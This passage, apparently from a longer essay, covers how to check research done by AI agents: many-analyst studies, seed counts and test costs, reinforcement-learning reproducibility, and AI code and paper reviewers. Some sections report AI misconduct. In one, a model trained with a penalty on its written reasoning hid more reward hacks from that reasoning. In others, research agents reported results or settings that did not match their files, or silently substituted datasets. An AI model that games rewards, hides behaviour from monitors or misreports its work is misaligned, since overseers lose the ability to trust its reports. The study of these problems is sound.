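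The raters may also have rewarded convention. Every team first reproduced a published study that found no effect. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that the highest scores may have gone to run-of-the-mill analyses that resembled that study, and that a less conventional analysis could be closer to the truth. A reviewer who rewards convention would have approved of dividing by answer length in PPO, since all five well-known implementations that Liu and colleagues examined did it.

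The largest of these studies is *Same data, different analysts* (Gould, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), in which 174 teams analysed data on blue tits and eucalyptus trees. Some teams found strong effects, some found weak ones, and some found effects opposite to the average trend. Gould and colleagues measured how far each result lay from the mean, so errors in opposite directions could not cancel out. Analyses far from the mean were no more likely than the others to have received poor peer reviews or to have used an unusual set of variables. Breznau and colleagues also mention two earlier studies, of 65 and 164 teams, whose organisers had little success explaining the results with peer ratings and a few other variables.

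### A dispute over one variable

Borjas and Breznau claim that teams in favour of immigration reported more positive effects than teams opposed to it because they designed their analyses differently. Combinations of five decisions, including whether to measure immigration as a total or as a yearly flow and which survey years to use, accounted for about two thirds of the difference. No single decision had much effect, so a reviewer who approved them one at a time could have found nothing unusual in any of them.

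Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers and then reanalysed the data. They report that the result depends on how Borjas and Breznau coded a variable. The coding effectively dropped 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the claim, and when Auspurg and Brüderl corrected the coding, the effect was no longer statistically significant. In the preprint of their comment, they add that Borjas and Breznau used a different outcome variable and weighting from the 2022 paper, and that both decisions contributed to the effect. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reject the criticism.

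Breznau had led the 2022 study, so this pair was probably as alert to the problem as any authors could be. They had also estimated the effect in 883 ways and found it in 88% of them, but such a test varies only the choices that somebody has thought to list. Auspurg and Brüderl called the coding an error after working through the data themselves. The two pairs of specialists have the same data and code, and they still disagree about whether the finding holds. Their dispute concerns the effect of researchers' views, and the critics' abstracts don't mention the peer scores.

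### How much judgement saves

Good judgement kept the checking time manageable in the worked example at the start, where a checker flagged about 12 of 200 choices and two of the 12 were consequential. The table compares four ways of handling the flagged choices, using the same reading, judging and testing times. Only choices that the checker considers important get a two-hour test.

| Judgement of flagged choices | Choices tested | Total time | Consequential choices caught | Time per catch |
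|---|---|---|---|---|
| None dismissed | 11.8 | 28.2 hours | 2 | 14.1 hours |
| Half dismissed at random | 5.9 | 16.4 hours | 1 | 16.4 hours |
| Half the false alarms dismissed, both real problems kept | 6.9 | 18.4 hours | 2 | 9.2 hours |
| All false alarms dismissed, both real problems kept | 2 | 8.6 hours | 2 | 4.3 hours |

Making all 200 choices took 10 hours, so only the perfect judge catches both problems in less time. A judge who dismisses choices at random spends more time per problem caught than a checker who tests everything, because the time spent reading and judging stays the same while the judge misses half of the real problems.

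The many-analyst studies suggest that experts who read a description of an analysis are closer to the second row than to the fourth. They don't show that a reviewer of experiment code would do as badly, because the raters saw summaries, while a code reviewer can see the line itself. The raters also judged the quality of whole analyses and weren't asked which decision would change the answer if a team reversed it. A reviewer asked that directly might do better.

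The subject matter differs too. Silberzahn and colleagues expect analytic choices to matter most in complex datasets with many possible covariates, and leave open how much such choices matter in simple experiments with a few conditions. A comparison of two training methods on one benchmark has fewer possible covariates. But the team that runs it also generates the data, so it has to choose the training setup as well as the analysis.

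Someone ranking models from written descriptions also cannot see paper-code discrepancies, where a team's code does something different from what the team says it did. In the immigration study, the organisers checked every team's code. Some teams changed their results or conclusions after learning that the organisers could not reproduce them, either because the code contained mistakes or because it specified a different model from the one the team had intended.

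### Methods that few people can check

Some methods are familiar to so few people that a qualified checker is hard to find. Before the second round of ratings, Silberzahn and colleagues asked the analysts how familiar they were with each technique the teams had used. Thirty-four answered "familiar" or "very familiar" for multiple regression, a standard technique, but only three did for Bayesian clustering with a Dirichlet process, which one team had used.

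That team reported an odds ratio of 1.71, the third highest, with a margin of error from 1.70 to 1.72. Most of the other teams' margins were at least 0.4 wide. Anyone who compares the margins can see that this analysis is different and ask why, without understanding clustering. Finding out which decision made the margin so narrow, and whether it was a mistake, takes someone who knows the technique. Only three of the several dozen analysts, who came from statistics, economics, psychology and other fields, knew it, and some of those three may have been on that team.

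This problem is worse when the author is an AI agent that has read far more of the literature than its supervisor, because it may pick a method that none of the supervisor's colleagues know either. The supervisor could require methods that people in the group understand. That would make the work easier to check, but the group would sometimes have to give up a better method. The supervisor could also still miss alternatives, since someone who understands multiple regression well may not think of leaving out a covariate.

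But an agent that knows more than its supervisor may also make fewer poor choices, leaving less for the supervisor to catch. In the worked example, if the share of consequential choices fell from 2% to 0.5%, the 200 choices would contain one instead of four. The checker would still flag about ten harmless choices, and would spend about 25 hours for a one-in-two chance of catching the consequential one. Checking a better agent takes almost as long as checking a worse one, so each problem caught takes much more time. Whether the supervisor can stop checking then depends on knowing that the agent is better, which is hard to establish without checking.

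### When the checker no longer makes the choices

The raters in the red-card and immigration studies had analyzed the same data themselves before they judged anyone else's analysis. A researcher who hands implementation to agents gradually loses this first-hand experience, and may keep some kinds of knowledge longer than others.

Knowledge of the codebase is probably the easiest kind of expertise to keep. In Bosu and colleagues' data, people who had reviewed a file several times wrote mostly useful comments, and editing it more often brought no further gain. At Mozilla, people who had completed more reviews missed fewer bugs. A supervisor who keeps reading an agent's pull requests could therefore stay familiar with the code. However, almost all the reviewers in both studies worked in organisations where people wrote code by hand, so neither study can show how well someone reviews after years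 of not writing any.

It is harder to keep up knowledge of the alternatives by reading, because finished code contains only the option its author chose. In the red-card study, the choice that seems to have mattered most was whether to include a player's league and club among the covariates. The analysts saw its importance only when they compared their results. The leader of one team then ran a preliminary reanalysis and found that these two covariates might explain why some teams had found no significant effect. The leader learned what the alternative would do by trying it. Researchers who write their own experiments routinely learn this way, for instance when a run fails and they change a setting to find out why. If an agent handles the failure and reports only the final version, the supervisor learns nothing about the options that didn't work.

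### Recognising a poor choice and finding one

The strongest reply to this is that a checker can have help finding the poor choice. Recognising a problem that someone has pointed out usually takes much less skill than finding it. In the planted-bug experiments, almost half of the developers who had missed the SQL injection found it once they knew that the code contained some vulnerability. An editor can also see that a chapter contradicts an earlier one without being able to write the novel.

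The league and club covariates support this reply. Fitting the models takes statistical training, but following the argument about these covariates doesn't. The dataset recorded each player's league and club when the organisers collected the data, but it counted red cards from his whole career. A player who got most of his red cards in Spain and then moved to England would appear as a player in the English league. Any football fan can see why that might distort the result, and may even judge the problem better than a statistician who doesn't know how often players move.

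After the reanalysis, though, the analysts disagreed about whether including the two covariates was defensible. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used them to rerun their models without them, then let each team decide which version to keep. Several kept at least one of the covariates. So pointing out the choice let everybody see that it might matter and measure by how much, but it didn't settle which option was right. The measurement may be enough for someone deciding whether to rely on the study, because it shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice. If the conclusion holds under both options, they don't need to know which one is right.

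Whether someone can judge a choice depends a lot on what they are told about it. In the second round of ratings, the experts had a list of seven concerns and had seen every team's results. They could recognise the concerns in an analysis, but their ratings still didn't track its result. Someone can know that an analysis leaves out many cases without knowing that the effect disappears when those cases are put back. Hearing about a possible problem can lead people to test whether it affects their results. In the same study, one team discovered that five outliers strongly influenced its result and told the others. Several teams then checked their own analyses and found that a few outliers were not driving their results. They needed no special insight once they had heard what to look for, but they did have to run the check.

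People can also agree on a conclusion without agreeing on which choices were best. After the analysts in the red-card study had seen and discussed all 29 results, their opinions moved closer together. In the final survey, 78% agreed that the relationship was positive and that its cause was unknown. They could see that most reasonable analyses gave results in the same direction, which they could not have learned from any single analysis. The project took about 20 months, so few teams would have the time to check an experiment this way.

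The difference between recognising and finding therefore matters most when finding takes little effort or when someone else does it. A supervisor who is told that "the new method wins if unreadable answers are left out, and loases if they count as wrong" can make a sensible decision without knowing how to write the scoring program. The same supervisor may spend an afternoon reading the program and never notice the line that handles unreadable answers. To write the message, someone had to suspect that the treatment of unreadable answers might matter, and then score the answers both ways.

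## Testing whether a choice changed the result

Testing the treatment of unreadable answers takes seconds, but testing a choice that affects training means training the model again.

Reading the code is often no substitute for running a test, because each update in a training run changes the starting point for the next. In reinforcement learning, each update also changes the answers the model writes, which become the data for later updates. A reader can work out what a line does to a single update, as Liu and colleagues did for the averaging rule, but not the combined effect of thousands of updates. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) tested a setting that rescales the targets for the part of the system that predicts future reward. Across five simulated bodies learning to move, the setting was crucial for two, helped two slightly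 and made the fifth significantly worse. Even after seeing the results, they were "not sure why" it mattered so much.

### How many configurations to try

Suppose a study contains k choices with two options each. Changing one choice at a time takes k + 1 configurations, the original plus one for each change. Testing every combination takes 2^k. Because results vary from run to run, researchers repeat each configuration with several random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random parts of a run, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the data. The table gives the number of runs with five seeds per configuration.

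| Choices | One at a time | One at a time, plus every pair | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 55 | 80 |
| 10 | 55 | 280 | 5,120 |
| 20 | 105 | 1,055 | 5,242,880 |

Testing one choice at a time misses interactions. If a script has two safeguards against runaway training and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, so each appears unnecessary even though removing both would make the run collapse. Testing pairs would catch this case, but not one with three safeguards where any one is enough.

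Changing one choice at a time also makes poor use of the runs. With ten choices and 55 runs, each comparison uses only ten runs, five per option. If the team instead picked all ten options at random for each run, every comparison could use all 55 runs, about 27 per option. However, this measures a choice's average effect across many versions of the study, which may differ from its effect in the version the team ran. Random picking can also produce versions that don't learn at all. When Andrychowicz and colleagues sampled every choice at random, performance was very bad, probably because one unsuitable setting can be enough to prevent learning.

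### How many runs per configuration

The number of seeds depends on how much results vary between seeds and how small a difference the checker wants to detect. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the difference, the usual formula for the number of runs per arm (each of the two configurations in a comparison) is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference of size δ four times out of five. With a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds and an effect of 1 point, each arm needs 16 × 2² = 64 runs, or 128 in total. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs.

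Verma applies the same formula to his own training runs, where the spread is about 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per arm, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. He concludes that almost nobody's 2-point gains are defensible, "including, until we did this arithmetic, most of ours".

A test with too few runs is especially misleading when it finds no difference. With five seeds per arm and a spread of 2 points, a checker can reliably detect only differences of about 3.6 points or more, so a choice that changes the result by 2 points will usually appear harmless. Testing many choices also risks false alarms. If a checker tests ten harmless choices independently, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%.

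Sometimes the checker can rerun the new method and the baseline under the other option and see whether the new method still wins, without measuring the effect of the choice itself. If the new method still leads by about 5 points and the spread is 2, the formula gives three runs of each method, though it slightly underestimates the number needed when there are so few runs. If the lead is 1 point, each method needs 64 runs. Conclusions with a wide margin therefore take far fewer runs to check than those with a narrow one.

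Measuring how far the choice moves the lead takes more runs, because it means comparing two differences, each between two noisy averages. This requires four arms instead of two, and twice as many runs per arm. Detecting a 1-point change in the lead would take 512 runs.

### Deep reinforcement learning, 2017 to 2020

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) ran into these problems years before language models dominated the field. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), so anyone who had labelled the better group "new method" could have reported an improvement. According to *How Many Random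 Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own.

Henderson and colleagues compared three implementations of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. With the same network design, the implementations scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running body. A paper that reported beating "TRPO" could have used any of the three as its baseline.

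In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) studied why PPO had outperformed TRPO, the earlier algorithm it refines. The standard PPO code contained nine details that the PPO paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during training. The team had only enough computing power to test every combination of four of these details, which required 16 configurations with five seeds each, repeated at several learning rates. Testing all nine this way would have required 512 configurations.

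They then ran both algorithms with and without the implementation details to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the details. Each score in the table is an average over at least 80 trained agents.

| Algorithm and details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
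| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Standard PPO beats plain TRPO by 501, 470 and 220 points on the three bodies. When neither algorithm has the implementation details, PPO trails by 56 points on Walker2d, which is within the margin of error, and leads by only 99 and 88 on the other two. Most of the advantage researchers had credited to the algorithm came from those details.

The Humanoid results also show what testing one change at a time can miss. Switching from plain TRPO to plain PPO adds 88 points, and adding the details to TRPO adds 444. If these gains added up, making both changes would give a score of about 1,118, but the actual score is 806. With the details in place, TRPO scores higher than PPO. However, Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best set of details for TRPO but took PPO's from the standard code, so TRPO's extra tuning may explain part of the reversal.

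Andrychowicz and colleagues went much further, listing more than 50 choices that they could each change in a single program. Even with two options per choice, 50 choices have over a quadrillion combinations, so they sorted the choices into eight groups whose members seemed likely to interact. They sampled options at random within one group at a time and kept everything else at settings known to work. They put the learning rate in every group because it probably interacts with many other choices. They trained more than 250,000 agents, using three seeds per configuration.

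One of the most influential choices, which papers rarely mention, was to start the last layer of the network with smaller weights. This alone raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. Clipping the value loss, one of the nine details in the PPO code, is standard practice, but it hurt performance at every threshold tested. Even with 250,000 agents, the design cannot reveal most interactions between choices in different groups.

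### Seeds and spreads in language models

Research on language models has the same problem, and its runs are larger and more expensive. *Part I* cites the 2020 studies as its model and tests popular reinforcement learning techniques separately in one codebase. Two of them, per-token averaging and a particular way of normalising advantages, were enough to make the plain PPO loss outperform more complicated algorithms. Readers of the papers that introduced those algorithms could easily have credited the gains to the algorithms' extra components.

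Some of the variation comes from testing the model, even without retraining it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The variation was largest on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, so one more right answer adds about 3 points. A checker can reduce the effect of this variation with relatively little compute by testing the same model many times and averaging the scores.

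Repeated tests cannot replace repeated training. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared networks with and without memory in a small simulated world. Detecting a 5-point gap took 43 seeds when each trained network was tested once, and 36 when each was tested three times. The study's three pilot seeds were enough to detect only gaps of about 20 points or more. The choice of measure mattered even more than repeated testing. Detecting a 5-point difference took 369 seeds when the measure was a yes-or-no verdict on whether a network had learned a second task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) similarly warns that 200 test questions are not equivalent to 200 independent training seeds.

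*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that compared training recipes for some time before checking how much the results of a single recipe varied. The check kept the data, settings and benchmark fixed and changed only the seed, which controlled some of the starting weights and the order of the data. The variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. The earlier comparisons had reported differences too small to distinguish from this variation.

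The spread varies greatly between setups. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, it was half a point or less for models with 32 billion parameters and somewhat larger for models with 7 billion. *SD-Search* (2026) trained a small model to answer questions with a search tool and found a spread of 0.8 points in its average score. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents train language models, most spreads were between 1 and 3 points. The last column applies the rule of thumb to these figures.

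| Setup | Seeds | Spread in points | Runs per arm to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 32 billion parameters | 3 | 0.5 or less | 4 or fewer |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 7 billion parameters | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 8 to 16 |
| *SD-Search*, average score | 5 | 0.8 | 11 |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym*, most results | 3 | 1 to 3 | 16 to 144 |

The low figures show that careful testing is sometimes feasible. *SD-Search* beat one rival by 2.4 points and scored higher on every seed, so five seeds were enough to support that claim. The same five seeds also showed that its score was practically equal to another rival's.

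But a spread estimated from three runs is very uncertain. The true spread could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times the estimate, and the number of runs needed grows with the square of the spread. Three seeds can easily mislead. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, models trained by the agent Claude Code averaged 70.5 on programming problems, against 63.9 for those trained by the agent Codex. The Codex models had a spread of 6.9 points, so the 6.6-point gap could easily be chance.

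### Prompts, baselines and scoring

Running more seeds doesn't reveal the effect of a choice that shifts every run in the same direction. When *ReasonBENCH* (2025) improved the prompts and the parsers (the programs that extract a final answer from a model's text), average scores rose but the confidence intervals stayed about as wide. A parser that rejects correct answers in an unusual format rejects them in every run, so adding seeds gives a more precise estimate of the wrong score. A researcher has to change the parser to see the problem.

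The choice of baseline can change how models rank. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) examined how much models improve when they reason in writing before they answer. Measuring this gain requires a baseline score without reasoning. Researchers can either ask the model to answer directly, in which case it may reason anyway, or force it to. On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, switching between these baselines reversed which model gained more in 142 of 406 pairs. Under a more lenient scoring rule, which looked at the content of an answer instead of requiring a strict match, the number fell to 84. The effect of the baseline therefore depended on the scoring rule, and a checker would have had to vary both to find this.

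None of these models had to be trained again. How much work a test takes depends largely on how early in the experiment the choice comes. A checker can test a scoring rule on saved answers, but testing a new prompt or baseline requires new answers, and testing a new averaging rule requires new models.

### A penalty on written reasoning

A test can also give the wrong result if researchers measure the wrong thing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while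 solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Google obtained these figures by analysing an existing run that was not part of any production model. In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the decline, although the evidence comes from one small run.

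A team that monitored only the written reasoning would have seen fewer mentions of shortcuts and might have kept the penalty. It would also have had to examine the solutions to learn that the model was hiding more of what it did. The penalty was a bug here because Google applied it by accident. It could be an implementation choice in a project whose plan called for penalising shortcuts but didn't say whether the penalty should cover the reasoning or only the final answer.

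### Ways to make testing cheaper

Testing only the 12 or so choices, out of 200, that the checker flagged in the opening account avoids most of the runs, but it doesn't test how those choices interact with the unflagged ones.

Another option is to run the test on a smaller model or for a shorter time. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) shows how this can fail. The study tested rewarding wrong answers if a second model judged that they had set up the problem correctly. At a twelfth of the full scale, every trend was flat. At full scale, the model learned to append the units that the answer-checking program required, which produced an apparent gain of 99% but no real gain. The small test did not reveal this flaw, and the study never included a large enough test with a valid scoring program.

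Small models can also be noisier, which reduces the saving. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the spread was 0.7 to 1.0 points for the smaller models and about 0.5 for the larger ones, so detecting the same difference with the smaller models would take two to four times as many runs. If a run with 7 billion parameters takes about a fifth as much compute as one with 32 billion, the saving falls from nearly 80% to between 10% and 60%. Small runs are most useful for finding large effects, such as a setting that stops a model from learning, and least useful for ruling out a difference of about a point at full scale.

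When each run takes little compute, researchers can try many reasonable combinations of choices and report the whole range of results. This is called multiverse analysis, and it suits data analysis better than model training. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) used it to re-examine published work in computational social science. In one case, the language model XLM-RoBERTa failed completely in 36 of the runs, while a much older and simpler method was robust and did about as well as several neural networks. The original study would probably have reached the same main conclusions with the simpler method. A single successful run would not have shown this or revealed the failures.

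In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had many AI agents analyse the same data independently, as in the many-analyst studies. Each agent made its own choices, so the researchers didn't have to list them in advance. Another AI system screened the analyses for methodological errors. On three datasets, the agents' conclusions varied widely, and the differences could be traced to particular choices in preparing the data, specifying the model and drawing inferences. This method helps researchers notice choices as well as test them.

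The range of results still depends on which agents do the analysis. Bertran and colleagues could shift the results by changing the agent's language model or persona, even among analyses that passed the screening. Agreement among agents is therefore weak evidence if they all tend to make the same choices, such as dividing by answer length.

Agents can also set up and run tests, which used to take much of a researcher's time. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), agents ran 10,469 experiments, but that is less than a tenth of the 108,000 combinations in the space they were searching. Some runs also had to be left out of the analysis of how the search progressed because they came from before a bug fix.

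Computing power then becomes the main expense. Suppose each training run takes half an hour, as in the automated alignment system that Chen, Wen and Kirchner built, and an hour of computing costs $3, an invented price. Detecting a 1-point effect with a 2-point spread takes 128 runs, which cost $192. Testing all 12 or so flagged choices would cost about $2,270, excluding the cost of having someone read the results. By comparison, making all 200 choices took a person ten hours, or $1,500 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers. If the checker needs to detect only 5-point effects, six runs per choice are enough by the rule of thumb, and testing all the flagged choices would cost about $106. If each run took two days, even those tests would cost about $10,000.

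## AI systems as reviewers of research code

An AI reviewer can read code for a few cents, but in the opening account reading took only 1.7 of the 28 hours that a checker spent on 200 choices. The checker spent the rest judging and testing the flagged choices. An AI reviewer therefore restores the generation-verification gap only if it raises few false alarms, judges correctly which choices matter, or runs the tests itself. It must also find the consequential choices.

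### OpenAI's code reviewer

An AI system reviews every internal pull request at OpenAI. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how they trained it as part of the coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It can search the whole repository and run programs, whereas most earlier AI reviewers received only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. Giving a GPT-5 model these abilities helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms, and training it for review improved it further. Such a reviewer could trace the averaging rule from the setting that selects it to the line that divides the loss, even if the two are in different files.

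The team gave up some recall for precision, because developers bypass a reviewer that is slow or often wrong. It wants comments that maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Here C_saved is what a correct comment saves, C_verification is the cost of having a person check the comment, and C_false alarm is the damage a wrong comment does. A comment is worth making if the result is above zero, which means that

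P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

Suppose a correct comment saves 10 hours of wasted work and a false alarm does harm equal to 10 minutes of lost work. If a person can confirm the problem in 5 minutes, an AI reviewer should comment when it is at least 2.5% sure. If confirming it takes 135 minutes, as judging and testing one choice did in the opening account, the reviewer should be at least 24% sure. If a correct comment saves only two hours, a 135-minute check is never worthwhile, even when the reviewer is certain. These numbers are invented, but the formula favours comments on bugs over comments on implementation choices, because bugs are usually quicker to confirm. A reviewer that follows it will leave many doubtful choices unmentioned, so the absence of a comment is weak evidence that a line is harmless.

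The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Developers therefore find many of the comments worth acting on, but these figures don't measure how many problems the reviewer missed.

Trębacz and colleagues also tested how much computation a review needs. They had GPT-5.1-Codex review code with different token budgets and checked whether it found issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the known high-severity issues using a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used to write the code. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. Their explanation is that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually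 takes only a few targeted checks.

This is direct evidence of a positive gap, but the team itself reports limits. As the budget shrank, recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test set also held only issues that people had already identified, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all issues the reviewer finds. Because an earlier AI reviewer had supplied those issues, the set probably leaves out the kinds that AI reviewers tend to miss. The test also compares only token use, while most of the effort in the opening account was a person's time.

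### Papers that differ from their code

Research code often comes with a paper that an AI reviewer can compare it with. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 635 paper-code discrepancies to test how well language models find them. Of these, 92 are real and come from complaints on GitHub and from published attempts to reproduce machine learning papers. GPT-5 created the other 543 by altering the code of existing projects. In one real case, the paper describes scaling and shifting a network's values by two learned quantities, but the code first squeezes both quantities into the range from 0 to 1.

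Each of 22 models received a paper with its code and listed the discrepancies it found. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones. Models did worse when the paper and code were longer, and most did worst on the newest papers, which they were less likely to have seen in training.

The models had most difficulty with paper omissions, where the code contains an important component that the paper doesn't mention. These discrepancies are the closest to implementation choices. A model can search the code for a step that the paper describes, but to find an omission it has to decide which of thousands of lines the paper should have mentioned.

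False alarms were a smaller problem than missed discrepancies. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the models' reports on 20 papers by hand and pooled the 129 discrepancies they confirmed. GPT-5 found 51% of them with a precision of 88%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 41% with a precision of 95%. Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider low recall the more serious failure, because a person can filter out false alarms, but an unreported discrepancy gives false assurance.

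A newer system, described in *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), does considerably better. It divides the work among several AI agents. Some extract claims from the paper and look for them in the code. Others pick out notable details in the code and look for them in the paper. The two groups then negotiate over claims that the code-side agents may have overinterpreted, and a filter removes details too minor for a paper to mention. The table shows results on the 92 real discrepancies.

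| Method | Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | GPT-5.4 | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| Several agents without negotiation or filter | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Dude | GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 93.7% |
| Dude | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.0% | 93.2% |

The same AI judge decided which reports matched the known discrepancies in every row, so the rows can be compared with each other. They are not strictly comparable with the earlier 46.7%, which came from a different judge. Organising the search differently raised GPT-5.4's recall by 22 points while using only 7% more tokens. The gain was largest for paper omissions, at 28.5 points on average across four models. In 20 recent conference papers, Dude found 45 valid discrepancies and a single agent found 29, and each reported three invalid ones.

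A system with high recall on SciCoQA may still miss most consequential choices. The standard GRPO formula divides by answer length, so if a paper gives that formula and the code follows it, there is no discrepancy to report, even if the division determines the result. SciCoQA also leaves out standard engineering practices that papers normally omit.

Dude's filter has a harder task, which is to judge whether a detail is relevant to the paper's contribution. Liu, Zhao and colleagues want it to keep code that stores numbers at low precision when the paper is about compressing models, but drop the same code when the paper is about a new way of processing text. This guess at what matters is sensible but can be wrong. A filter that relies on what papers usually discuss could easily drop the small starting weights that mattered so much in the study by Andrychowicz and colleagues.

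### Auditing logs as well as code

Some choices leave no trace in either the paper or the final code. If an agent ran ten versions of an experiment and reported the best, only the record of its runs shows this. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how much such records help an AI auditor. They used projects from two systems that carry out research on their own, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and looked for four design flaws:

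- inappropriate benchmark selection, such as choosing easy datasets
- data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training
- metric misuse, where the reported measure flatters the method
- post-hoc selection, where the system tries many versions and reports the one with the best test result

The test set for each flaw had 200 examples, half of them flawed, so guessing would be right half the time. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

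| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Flawed projects caught, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

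With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as random guessing. With the logs and code, it was most accurate on data leakage, which is a bug under almost any plan. It raised the most false alarms about benchmark selection, where competent researchers can disagree. The comparison is not quite fair, because the team planted some of the flaws, including cases of leakage, and planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones.

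An accuracy of 74% would also be less useful in practice, where fewer than half of projects have a given flaw. If 100 of 1,000 projects were flawed, the auditor would catch 78 of them but wrongly flag 270 of the 900 sound ones, so only 22% of the projects it flagged would be flawed. Its instructions also named the flaw and gave rules for detecting it, which nobody could do for a choice they hadn't noticed.

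Luo and colleagues also found choices they had not set out to look for. In several runs, the systems used only part of the dataset they had received or made up a new one, and the finished paper sometimes didn't mention it. In one log, the system's stated reason was faster training or prototyping. The decision was defensible for a trial run, but it changed what the reported accuracy meant.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three newer agents write 117 complete papers on 13 computer science topics. The agents were Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5). An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference (5.42). The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code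 and logs. Average scores fell by 0.85 for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code, and almost all the papers fell below the acceptance threshold.

The drop does not isolate the effect of seeing the files, because the reviewers and their instructions also changed. Manual inspection gives clearer evidence. Two of the researchers examined each paper with its files and found that the reported results or settings did not match the files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Depending on the agent, the experiments in 18% to 33% of papers departed from the plan, for example by leaving out a baseline it had named. Someone reading only the manuscript could not have detected most of these discrepancies.

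In their own inspection, Zhang and colleagues checked only what they could verify objectively, such as whether a number in the paper matches the results file. An AI reviewer with access to the files should be able to do many of these checks. The agents also tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when they had cited newer ones. Nothing in the files contradicts that choice, so a reviewer has to know the field to object to it.

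### Expert opinions of AI reviews

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Human referees wrote some of the reviews, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the others. The AI reviewers could open the supplementary files for every paper and the source code for 74% of them.

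The scientists judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. GPT-5.2 made more factual mistakes (86% of its criticisms were correct, compared with 92% of the human reviewers'), but its points were more significant.

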